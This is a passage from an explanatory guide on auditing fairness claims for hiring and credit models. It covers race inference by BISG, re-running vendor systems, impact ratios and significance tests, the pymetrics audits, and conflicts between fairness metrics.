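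The usual alternative is to infer the missing labels. Brown lists inference among the options for vendors with little demographic data and advises them to talk to a privacy professional first. New York audits cannot use inference because DCWP rules out imputed or inferred data. In US lending, by contrast, regulators have relied on it because creditors generally may not collect race outside mortgages, including in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans.

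The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines the racial make-up of the people who share a surname with where members of each group live:

$$\text{probability of group } k = \frac{a_k\,b_k}{\sum_j a_j\,b_j}$$

Here $a_k$ is the share of people with the surname who belong to group $k$, $b_k$ is the share of that group's members who live in the person's area, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and 0.2% of the country's Black residents and 0.05% of its White residents live in a certain area. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 0.0008/(0.0008 + 0.0003), or about 0.73. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, which doesn't hold when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

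*STRATA* (2025) gives an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of 433,825 Black voters, it labelled 280,480 (65%) as Black and 140,072 as White. The paper's accuracy figure for the group, 73.9%, is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. An auditor should ask which of these two measures a vendor is quoting.

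Errors of this size can reverse a bias test's result. In the example's corrected records, 300 of 600 people are selected in group A and 126 of 330 in group B. If inference puts a third of group B (110 people) into group A and a tenth of group A (60 people) into group B, it is 82% accurate overall, about the same as in North Carolina. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the 110 include 42 selected people and the 60 include 30. The apparent selection rates become 312/650 = 0.48 for group A and 114/280 = 0.41 for group B, and the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.85. The groups look more alike than they are because each now includes people from the other.

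In practice, classification errors are often related to the selection decisions. According to *STRATA*, BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Suppose the 110 misclassified members of group B were more successful than the rest of their group, with 60 selected, and the 60 misclassified members of group A were less successful than the rest of theirs, with 20 selected. The apparent ratio would then be 0.59, so the same error rates would make the disparity look much worse than it is.

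Both effects appear in the North Carolina data, which Xin and colleagues linked to average car-insurance premiums by ZIP code, age and sex. Black drivers' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White drivers' using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using inferred race. Mixing the groups would by itself have cut the gap to $1.71, but both the errors and the premiums followed geography. For Asian drivers, inference shrank the gap from $2.04 to $1.77. This setting is unfavourable for inference because location is an input to both the labels and the premiums. A hiring model that ignores addresses might show less distortion, but that would need checking.

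One remedy is to keep the probabilities instead of turning them into labels, so that someone with a probability of 0.73 counts as 0.73 of a person in one group and 0.27 in another. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race, and they are self-selected. LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for the self-selection and got the direction of bias right but not its size. In the system it adopted, one team holds the race estimates and another holds the scores. They combine the two in encrypted form and decrypt only the totals, so neither team sees any individual's race beside that person's score. An outside auditor could perhaps replace one of the teams.

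That protects privacy and avoids assigning anyone a race, but the error remains. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that weighting by probabilities and assigning the most likely label both give biased estimates of disparities if race is still related to the outcome after accounting for name and location. The paper proposes a correction that uses surnames differently. As Xin and colleagues point out, the correction works only if surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and the other recorded facts are known. That condition would fail if, for example, a résumé screener reacted to foreign-sounding names.

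An auditor who has to use inferred labels should therefore find some people who also stated their group, count the labeling errors in each direction, and check whether mislabeled people fared differently from the rest. If they did not, the auditor can use the error rates to correct the ratio. In the case with the ratio of 0.85, this would recover the true ratio of 0.76. If they did, the auditor should report a range of possible ratios and be reluctant to give a verdict.

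### Running the system and applying the threshold

The auditor now sends the original inputs for all 930 applicants through the confirmed version and saves every response, including the error messages. In the example, 900 applicants get the same score as before and 30 get an error.

The auditor should record a failed run as a result. An auditor who converts the scans to a readable format and retries until every file works will be describing better software than the software that rejected those 30 people. If the vendor has fixed the scanner problem since 2025, the repeat run may score all 930. The auditor should then report the 2025 decisions and the current behaviour separately, because the vendor's claim was about 2025.

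Turning scores into decisions requires care because "at least 60" and "above 60" give different decisions for anyone who scores exactly 60. The customer may also have used a different cut-off for part of the year. If the cut-off is relative, such as the median or the top 100 applicants, restoring missing people to the data can move it and change decisions in both groups. The cut-off in the example is fixed, so group A's figures do not change.

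The auditor should apply the threshold used for real applications and count a blank score as a rejection, as the customer's system did.

### Computing the measures

The auditor writes the code for the rates and ratios from the written method, without looking at the vendor's script, and preferably in another programming language. The same calculation can give different results in different languages. In SQL, the usual language for databases, comparing a missing score with 60 gives neither true nor false, and the averaging function skips such cases, so a query that averages the comparison for group B returns 126/300. In the Python library pandas, with its ordinary number format, the same comparison gives false, and the average is 126/330. Each program looks correct to the person who wrote it, but the difference changes whether the vendor passes.

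The new code also needs testing. The auditor can run it on a made-up file with a known disparity and a few blank scores, and check whether it gives the right answer. This guards against errors that produce no warning. Roy and colleagues built a tool to diagnose the cause of disparities, and it was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they pointed it at the wrong columns of data, it failed in all 48 cases without warning.

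Here are the results for the example.

| | Vendor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300/600 = 0.50 | 300/600 = 0.50 |
| Group B | 126/300 = 0.42 | 126/330 = 0.38 |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Verdict at 0.8 | Pass | Fail |
| $z$ | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 95% sampling interval for the ratio | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.65 to 0.90 |

The $z$ values come from the two-sample formula given earlier. The vendor's combined selection rate for the two groups is 426/900 = 0.473, which gives a standard error of 0.0353 and $z$ = 0.08/0.0353 = 2.3. With the missing people restored, the combined rate is 426/930 = 0.458, which gives a standard error of 0.0341 and $z$ = 0.118/0.0341 = 3.5.

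For the intervals, the auditor works with the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios are lopsided: they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. With $x$ for the number selected and $n$ for the number of applicants in each group, the standard error of the logarithm is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_B}-\frac{1}{n_B}+\frac{1}{x_A}-\frac{1}{n_A}}$$

and the interval runs from the ratio times $e^{-1.96\,SE}$ to the ratio times $e^{1.96\,SE}$. The vendor's counts give an $SE$ of 0.079, so the limits are 0.84 × 0.856 = 0.72 and 0.84 × 1.168 = 0.98. The auditor's counts give 0.081, and limits of 0.65 and 0.90.

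Both intervals contain 0.8, although the verdict has changed. Neither set of counts is enough to tell whether the software's ratio would be above or below 0.8 for a larger pool of similar applicants. But the vendor's claim was about everyone who applied in 2025. The auditor has counted all of them, so the ratio of 0.76 has no sampling error.

The vendor's passing result was also weaker than it looked. The vendor's own counts give a $z$ of 2.3, which exceeds 1.96, so the gap between the groups is statistically significant. Under the EEOC guidelines, statistical significance matters as well as the ratio. DCWP sets no specific requirement for significance, which may be one reason a vendor would leave out $z$.

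### Comparing the result with the developer's

Sampling intervals are the wrong test of whether the auditor and the vendor agree. The auditor's 0.76 falls inside the vendor's interval of 0.72 to 0.98, so by that test the results match and the auditor has no reason to investigate the 30 missing people. But the interval only accounts for chance in which people happened to apply. That cannot explain any of the difference here, because 900 of the 930 people appear in both sets of records with the same decisions.

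If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor should expect an exact match. The comparison should cover the counts and, where possible, each person's decision, because a ratio the vendor reports as 0.84 could be anything from 0.835 to 0.845. One changed decision in 900 hardly moves the ratio, but it means the two procedures differ somewhere, and the auditor does not yet know what else that difference affects.

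If outputs vary between runs, the auditor should set a tolerance before comparing the results. The best basis is the software's own variation, which the auditor can measure by running it several times on identical inputs and recording how much the impact ratio varies. Some variation can come from the execution configuration, meaning the software, hardware and numerical precision with which the model runs. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one impact ratio for an income-prediction model ranged from 0.889 to 0.896 across configurations, so a tolerance of 0.01 would have been enough. By comparison, the vendor's and auditor's ratios in the example differ by 0.08.

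Without such a baseline, ordinary variation can be mistaken for a real effect. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that recommend one of five ways to train or adjust a model. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different rows of data, so the second figure overstates the effect of randomness alone. Tomar kept the true labels for measuring the gaps, so the result does not show that missing labels leave an impact ratio unaffected.

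When a result is close to the pass threshold, reproducing it within tolerance does not settle whether the system passes. If a vendor reports a ratio of 0.805 and the software's ratio moves by 0.01 from run to run, the auditor may well confirm the figure and still have to say that the pass depends on the run.

When the software scores the same people twice, the auditor should compare each person with themselves. Suppose the vendor recorded 126 selections among the 300 scored applicants in group B, and a repeat run selects 132. Treated as two separate samples, the rates of 0.42 and 0.44 give a $z$ of 0.5, which looks like nothing. The paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, ignores everyone whose decision stayed the same. With $b$ for the number who went from rejected to selected and $c$ for the number who went the other way,

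$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If six people moved up and none moved down, $z$ is 2.4, which suggests a systematic change, such as a slightly lower cut-off. (With so few changes, an exact calculation is better, and it gives a probability of about 3%.) If 36 moved up and 30 moved down, $z$ is only 0.7, and there is no sign of a shift. But the decisions are unstable, with a flip rate of 22%, which is arguably the more serious finding.

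Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 48 models before and after an adjustment meant to make their risk scores more accurate for each group. On average, the equalized-odds gap barely changed, but it narrowed in 19 models, widened in 28 and stayed the same in one.

Auditors also use pairs in new independent tests. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each applicant once as they are and once with sex, race and age-related details set to those of the favoured group, then flags the decisions that change. This takes only two queries per applicant. Because the inputs differ on purpose, a changed decision is evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether the vendor's figure was right.

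### Tracing the cause of a mismatch

The auditor can usually locate the cause by joining the two sets of results by application number and looking for where they differ. It makes sense to go through the possible causes in a fixed order, starting with those that are quick to check and affect every later step.

| Possible cause | What the auditor compares | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The people in each file | Someone appears in only one |
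| Labels | Each person's group | Same person, different group |
| Preprocessing | The prepared input for each person | Same résumé, different prepared input |
| Threshold | Scores and decisions | Same score, different decision |
| Code | Decisions and reported rates | Same decisions, different rate |
| Model version | Prepared inputs and scores | Same prepared input, different score |

The model version comes last in the table because the auditor has already checked it, and because a difference in scores often has a more ordinary cause listed earlier. A difference in execution configuration can produce the same symptom, so the auditor should rule that out before accusing the vendor of switching models.

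After finding a likely cause, the auditor tests it by replacing only that item with the vendor's version. In the example, running the auditor's code on the vendor's 900 records gives 126/300 and a ratio of exactly 0.84, so the missing records account for the whole difference. The auditor should still check the remaining items in the table, since two further errors could be cancelling each other out. If there are several causes, their separate effects may not add up to the total, so reporting the ratio after each correction is better than assigning each cause a share.

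### Error or defensible difference

A mismatch may come from the vendor's mistake, the auditor's mistake, or a difference between two reasonable methods. Before publishing, the auditor should send the vendor the 30 application numbers and ask for an explanation. The vendor might show that these applicants had withdrawn, in which case they don't belong in the count and the 0.84 stands.

If the applicants left out by the script had not withdrawn, omitting them would be an error by the vendor's own standard, because its claim covered everyone who applied. It would be an error whether or not anyone intended it, and even if the ratio had stayed above 0.8.

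The case would be harder if the vendor's report had said "all applicants with a score" and disclosed that 30 had none, because the figure would then be accurate for the method described. The vendor could argue that the model never assessed those 30 people, so a test of its judgement should exclude them. This argument has some merit, particularly if the purpose is to improve the model. But the 30 applicants lost their chance of an interview because the product could not read their files, and anyone deciding whether to use the product needs the ratio that includes them. New York City requires audits to state how many people they excluded because their sex or race was unknown, but not how many they excluded because they had no score. The auditor should report both ratios, explain that the 30 unscored applicants account for the difference, and say which ratio applies to the claim.

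Other differences are easier to classify. If the vendor reversed a comparison sign or joined labels to the wrong rows, it made an error. If it left out a group below 2% of the data and gave its reasons, or used another accepted formula for the interval, the difference is defensible, provided that the vendor chose the method before it saw the results. An auditor often cannot tell from the report alone when the vendor chose the method. The best evidence is dated test plans and saved output from earlier runs. Without either, the vendor will find it hard to show that it did not pick the version that passed.

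## One hiring vendor's models tested three times

The verdict on hiring models from the vendor pymetrics depended on how researchers grouped the records. The company tested its own models, researchers at Northeastern University audited them in 2020, and in 2026 a team from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities published an analysis of four years of the models' recommendations. All three groups applied the four-fifths rule.

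Pymetrics, which Harver has owned since 2022, screens applicants with short online games that it says measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. A model compares each applicant's play with that of successful employees in the role, then either recommends the applicant or does not. Applicants it does not recommend will probably never reach a human reviewer.

### The vendor's own tests

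Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built and tested a model at the time of the 2020 audit:

1. The employer had its high-performing employees in the role play the games, typically 50 to 100 people.
2. Pymetrics drew a comparison sample from its database of past players, to stand in for likely applicants.
3. It trained a model to tell the two sets of players apart, and searched for the combination of game-play features that gave the most accurate and least biased result.
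4. It ran the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with each group equally represented.
5. It calculated the lowest group's impact ratio, once with the top half of scores passing and once with the top 30%. If either ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics did not release the model.

The bias group seems to have been used both to guide the search in step 3 and for the final test. A search through many combinations will favour those that happen to give even results for these particular people, so the final ratio probably makes the model look slightly fairer than it is. A more serious limitation is that members of the bias group did not have to be applicants for the job in question.

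Pymetrics also published results for real applicants. Its researchers analyzed 60 models that 26 employers had commissioned in 2019 and 2020. The models had scored about 400,000 candidates in total. The average impact ratios were all well above 0.8: 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White ones, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with White ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men.

However, the Black–White ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. If they followed a bell curve with that average and spread, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8. A reader could have suspected this from the spread, but not from the averages alone.

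### What the 2020 audit examined

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and Wilson and colleagues carried out the audit that summer. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings, and also supplied the computing power. The auditors could publish unfavourable results, but first had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem. The non-disclosure terms covered only source code, data and internal manuals, and the auditors put the contract and budget online.

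Pymetrics knew which product the auditors would examine and that they might use fake data. The auditors did not tell the company what tests they planned, even when they needed its help to run the code. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors received eight notebooks, which are documents that combine program code with its output. One was a blank template and seven were from completed client projects. Only one of the seven came with the data used to train and test the model. The auditors did all their work on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up, and afterwards watched an employee train, test and release a model.

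| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do models take sex or race as an input? | No, and they use no obvious substitutes such as zip codes |
| Can a client get a biased model released by supplying bad data? | The auditors could not manage it |
| Can an employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer guard against it |
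| Do choices in preparing the data distort the bias test? | Not enough to change the verdict |

The auditors tried to get a biased model past the bias test by acting as a dishonest client with full control over the employee data. Such a client might submit employees from a single demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 people. Every path through the code ended at the bias test, and either the resulting model failed it or the search found a compliant model despite the bad data.

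The last question in the table concerned missing values. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills each gap with the median value for that feature. This could distort the test if groups differ in how often they skip games or in how they play, and the auditors found significant differences in both. So they filled the gaps in the bias group using several other algorithms and ran the model again. The model passed the four-fifths test at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, which is stricter than the two cut-offs pymetrics used.

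This was the closest the audit came to re-performance, and it covered one model. For the other projects, the auditors inspected code. Pymetrics had picked most of those projects, five of them at random. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith, but they would have relied on that assumption less if they had drawn the sample from a full client list.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, with stated exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard, or to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and their conclusion does not cover models customised for particular clients. They also excluded the company's "back-testing", in which it repeats the bias test on a model's real applicants after release.

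That exclusion matters because the auditors relied on back-testing without examining it. They could not directly check whether the bias group resembled real applicants. They noted this problem and called back-testing a reasonable safeguard against it, since pymetrics said it withdrew and replaced models that failed.

### From pooled results to single positions

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4,197,168 job applications submitted from December 2018 to December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

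Across all applications combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, which agrees with the vendor's finding that no group fell below 0.8. The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position.

Invented numbers for the warehouse and finance jobs in the Stanford HAI example show why that can matter.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
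|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule on its own, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. Favoring other Black applicants for the warehouse job does not help a Black applicant who was turned down for the finance job.

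Pooling jobs can also hide disparities when both jobs disadvantage the same group. Suppose 80 of 100 White applicants and 180 of 300 Black applicants are selected for a job that is easier to get, while 120 of 300 White applicants and 28 of 100 Black applicants are selected for a harder one. The ratios of Black to White selection rates are 0.75 and 0.70. The pooled selection rates are 50% for White applicants and 52% for Black applicants, because most of the Black applicants applied for the easier job to get.

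Pooling can create a disparity too. If two groups have equal selection rates within each of two jobs, but one group applies mostly for the job that is harder to get, that group's pooled selection rate will be lower.

An auditor who needs a combined figure can avoid the distortion from where people apply. For each job, the auditor calculates how many Black applicants would have been selected at that job's overall rate, subtracts the number actually selected, and then adds up the differences. In the example with the easy and hard jobs, the expected numbers are 195 and 37 and the actual numbers are 180 and 28, so the combined shortfall is 24 people. In the warehouse and finance jobs, the surplus and the shortfall still cancel, so that pattern is visible only when each job's results are reported separately.

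Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The "corrected" column adjusts for the number of positions they tested.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
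|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group for each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

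Some accounts of the study misstate what these percentages measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives the 10.6% as a share of the jobs in the dataset, but it is a share of the 772 positions analysed for Black applicants. Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to an affected position, but that figure refers to applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

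The paper's tables also list an "aggregate" ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, while the pooled rates give 0.90. The lower figure is the average of the ratios for each position, which compare Black applicants' selection rate with that of the group selected most often for that position. White applicants average 0.962 on the same measure, so they were not the most-selected group for every position.

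Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026) in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that the warehouse and finance example was roughly the pattern she and her co-authors had found. The published tables can't be used to confirm this, because they report impact ratios, which never exceed 1 and so don't show how far ahead Black applicants were in the positions where they did best.

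### Small positions, many tests and missing race data

The study includes a position only if at least 30 applicants reported their race. As worded, the minimum applies to all groups together, so a position could qualify with far fewer than 30 Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the minimum to EEOC guidance, but the answers about small numbers in EEOC's *Questions & Answers* use examples rather than a fixed minimum. In one example, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the White rate, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact without other evidence.

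A minimum of 30 removes the most erratic ratios but does not make the remaining tests sensitive. Suppose a position has 30 Black and 300 White applicants, and the model recommends 58% of the White applicants. By the formula for the smallest detectable gap, the test would reliably detect a disparity only if the Black rate fell to about 31%, a ratio of 0.54. Many of the 690 positions without a corrected finding for Black applicants may have had too few applicants for the test to detect a disparity.

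Testing many positions creates the opposite problem. If every model were perfectly even-handed and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 772 tests would still produce about 39. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. It ranks the $m$ tests by p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

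$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted share of false alarms, here 5%. Every test up to rank $k$ then counts as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the correction accepts the first three. Without it, the fourth would count as well.

At that rate, about four of the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be false alarms. The true number may be higher, because the four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that did best. When a position has few applicants, which group does best depends partly on chance, and the ordinary z-test doesn't account for that. An auditor could check by shuffling the race labels within each position many times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears.

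Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC could investigate only the employers with a positive finding. But choosing cases by their low p-values lets false alarms accumulate, so an investigator who did so would want newer data on those positions. The uncorrected result makes more sense for an employer with only one position, which has no other tests to correct for. The corrected figures are better for a claim about the vendor as a whole. The difference is greatest for Hispanic applicants, where correction reduces the number of positions with a positive finding from 46 to 6.

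Race data are missing for 59.8% of applicants. Pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The two figures may be compatible, because employers decide whether pymetrics can collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues did not infer the missing race labels, and they had no names to infer them from.

They expect their results to understate the problem, since they could not count people who did not report a race or positions where too few people did. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because the 974 positions left out of the analysis of Black applicants may differ from the 772 included.

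Combining race with sex, which the 2020 audit had ruled out, made the results look worse. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. Part of the increase in adverse impact may come from the method, since dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most-selected group.

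### Rejection by every model

The study also looked at people who applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position independently turned down applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% were recommended for none, but this is only about 21 of 522 people.

Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Forty-two of its models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant to two positions that share a model would get the same score twice.

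For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. Rejections there matched what independent decisions would produce. But that experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in how well they suit a role. Some of the repeated rejection at pymetrics may reflect those differences, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality.

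They also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Only 939 applicants had results, because the company had changed its infrastructure since it built the models. Auditors who re-run old decisions years later should expect similar losses. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so no one was rejected by all of them.

### Why the audit and the later study can both be right

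The later findings do not show that the 2020 auditors made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics's procedure stopped the release of models that scored below 0.8 on the bias group. Bommasani and colleagues studied what happened when released models scored real applicants, which was outside the audit's scope. They cite the audit as support for the company's claim that it constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact.

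A model can pass one test and fail the other without any error in the code. Suppose 55% of White players and 50% of Black players in the bias group pass, for a ratio of 0.91. An investment bank then uses the model, and many of its White applicants come from finance courses whose graduates play the games much as the bank's current staff do. If 70% of the White applicants and 50% of the Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.71. Results from the bias group could not have predicted this, because the group was not drawn from the bank's applicants.

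The two studies also covered different models and periods. The auditors examined a handful of standard projects in one summer, whereas the later study's data span four years and may include customised models. Bommasani and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, on the company's advice, though some clients divide applicants into three or five tiers.

The later findings raise doubts about back-testing. If pymetrics withdrew every model that failed on real applicants, 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is a surprisingly large number. But back-testing can find a problem only after people have applied, and the study combines each position's applications over the whole period, so a position could be among the 82 even if pymetrics promptly withdrew its model. The company may also have back-tested some positions when they had too few applicants to reveal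 a gap. An auditor could settle this with the dated back-test results for those positions and the dates on which pymetrics replaced their models.

The cause of the disparities is also unknown. Bana told Smith that she had no causal evidence, but guessed that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race. She gave the example of a game that measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and said that risk tolerance may look different in someone living at the poverty line. She also suspected that the employees whose data trained the models were not very diverse.

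### The legal case for testing each position

Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled analysis an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the EEOC's guidance. The guidance mostly supports them. According to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, "adverse impact is determined first for the overall selection process for each job." The agency wrote its rules for employers and others who make selection decisions, and an average over 156 employers does not correspond to any single employer's decision.

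The same answer also creates a difficulty for the study, because the "overall selection process" runs from application to hiring and the pymetrics recommendation is only one stage of it. Under the guidance, an employer whose final hires for a job show no adverse impact usually does not have to examine each stage. The Supreme Court limited that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that a balanced final result does not excuse a pass-or-fail stage that screens out one group. A pymetrics rejection often has the same effect as failing such a stage, but employers use the recommendations differently, and the researchers did not have the employers' final decisions.

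A finding of adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination. The employer can show that the needs of the job justify the procedure, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. Their data cover hiring worldwide, with London the most common city, so US law probably does not apply to every position they flagged.

The law may be changing. Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC’s disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*, a law firm's analysis of the Justice Department opinion, explains that the department wants claimants to prove that a specific employment practice caused the disparity, and would presume that employers' practices are job-related. Constangy expects little change in federal enforcement, which had already turned away from disparate impact claims, and notes that states including California, New York and Texas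 have their own rules. A stricter test of causation would, if anything, strengthen the case for analyzing each employer separately, since a pooled figure cannot show what one employer's practice caused.

Testing by position and reporting the pooled figure beside it is therefore the better default for an auditor. A vendor looking for faulty software might prefer to group results by model, which would give larger samples because the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. But two employers using the same model can still attract different applicants, so grouping by model cannot replace the results for each position.

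Harver has not publicly answered these points and did not respond to requests for comment from Lichtenberg or from the Financial Times for *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*. Pymetrics's researchers had argued earlier that its models should be judged against the conventional tests employers would otherwise use, many of which produce larger racial gaps. That is a fair reason to choose pymetrics over such a test, but not a rebuttal to a finding that a particular position falls below 0.8.

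Bana gave Smith two further reasons why earlier research found less. That research covered far fewer positions, and some were overseas and perhaps outside US law. The second reason also applies to her own study.

Other researchers cannot easily check the position-level results. The data agreement barred the team from sharing the records and required it to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end on 31 December 2025. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis will need Harver to grant new access.

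## How metrics and test instruments change a bias result

Regrouping the records changed the verdict on the pymetrics models. Two testers who use the same records, groups and decisions can also disagree if they use different metrics or test instruments. A test instrument is the set of items, prompts and scoring rules that a tester uses to measure bias.

### The same decisions under two metrics

Suppose a lender tests its credit model on 400 past borrowers, 200 from group A and 200 from group B, and knows who repaid. The model approves anyone who scores at least 60. A confusion matrix compares the model's decisions with whether each borrower repaid.

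| | Group A, repaid | Group A, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90 | 10 | 48 | 42 |
| Rejected | 30 | 70 | 32 | 78 |

The model approves 100 of 200 people in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, so the impact ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But among people who repaid, it approves 75% in group A and only 60% in group B. Among those who defaulted, it approves 12.5% in group A and 35% in group B. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.225. The four-fifths rule doesn't limit that gap, but if the lender's own policy allows at most 0.15, the model fails. The selection rate counts all approvals alike, so in group B, approvals of people who defaulted make up for rejections of people who repaid.

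Fixing the errors would not settle the matter. A group's selection rate depends on its base rate $p$, here the share who repay:

$$\text{selection rate} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

Suppose the lender improves the model until group B has the same true-positive rate (TPR) as group A, 0.75, and the same false-positive rate (FPR), 0.125. Group B's base rate is 0.4, so its selection rate becomes 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.375. The equalized-odds gap is now zero, but the impact ratio has fallen to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

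In general, when two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by

$$(p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They illustrate it with a mortgage model that selects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. The model meets both criteria perfectly but identifies good borrowers no better than a lottery would.

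The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount, ProPublica found in 2016 that the tool labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved that a tool cannot generally satisfy both sides when base rates differ. If PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, then

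$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Suppose a tool flags defendants who it predicts will reoffend. In each of two groups, 60% of flagged defendants reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second reoffend, the false-positive rates, meaning the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, must be 40% and 27%. One side of a dispute could cite the equal 60% rates as evidence that the tool is fair, while the other could cite the unequal false-positive rates as evidence that it is biased. Repeating either side's calculation would confirm that side's figures.

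### Moving the threshold

The lender's model produces scores, and a different cut-off gives different results for the same 400 people.

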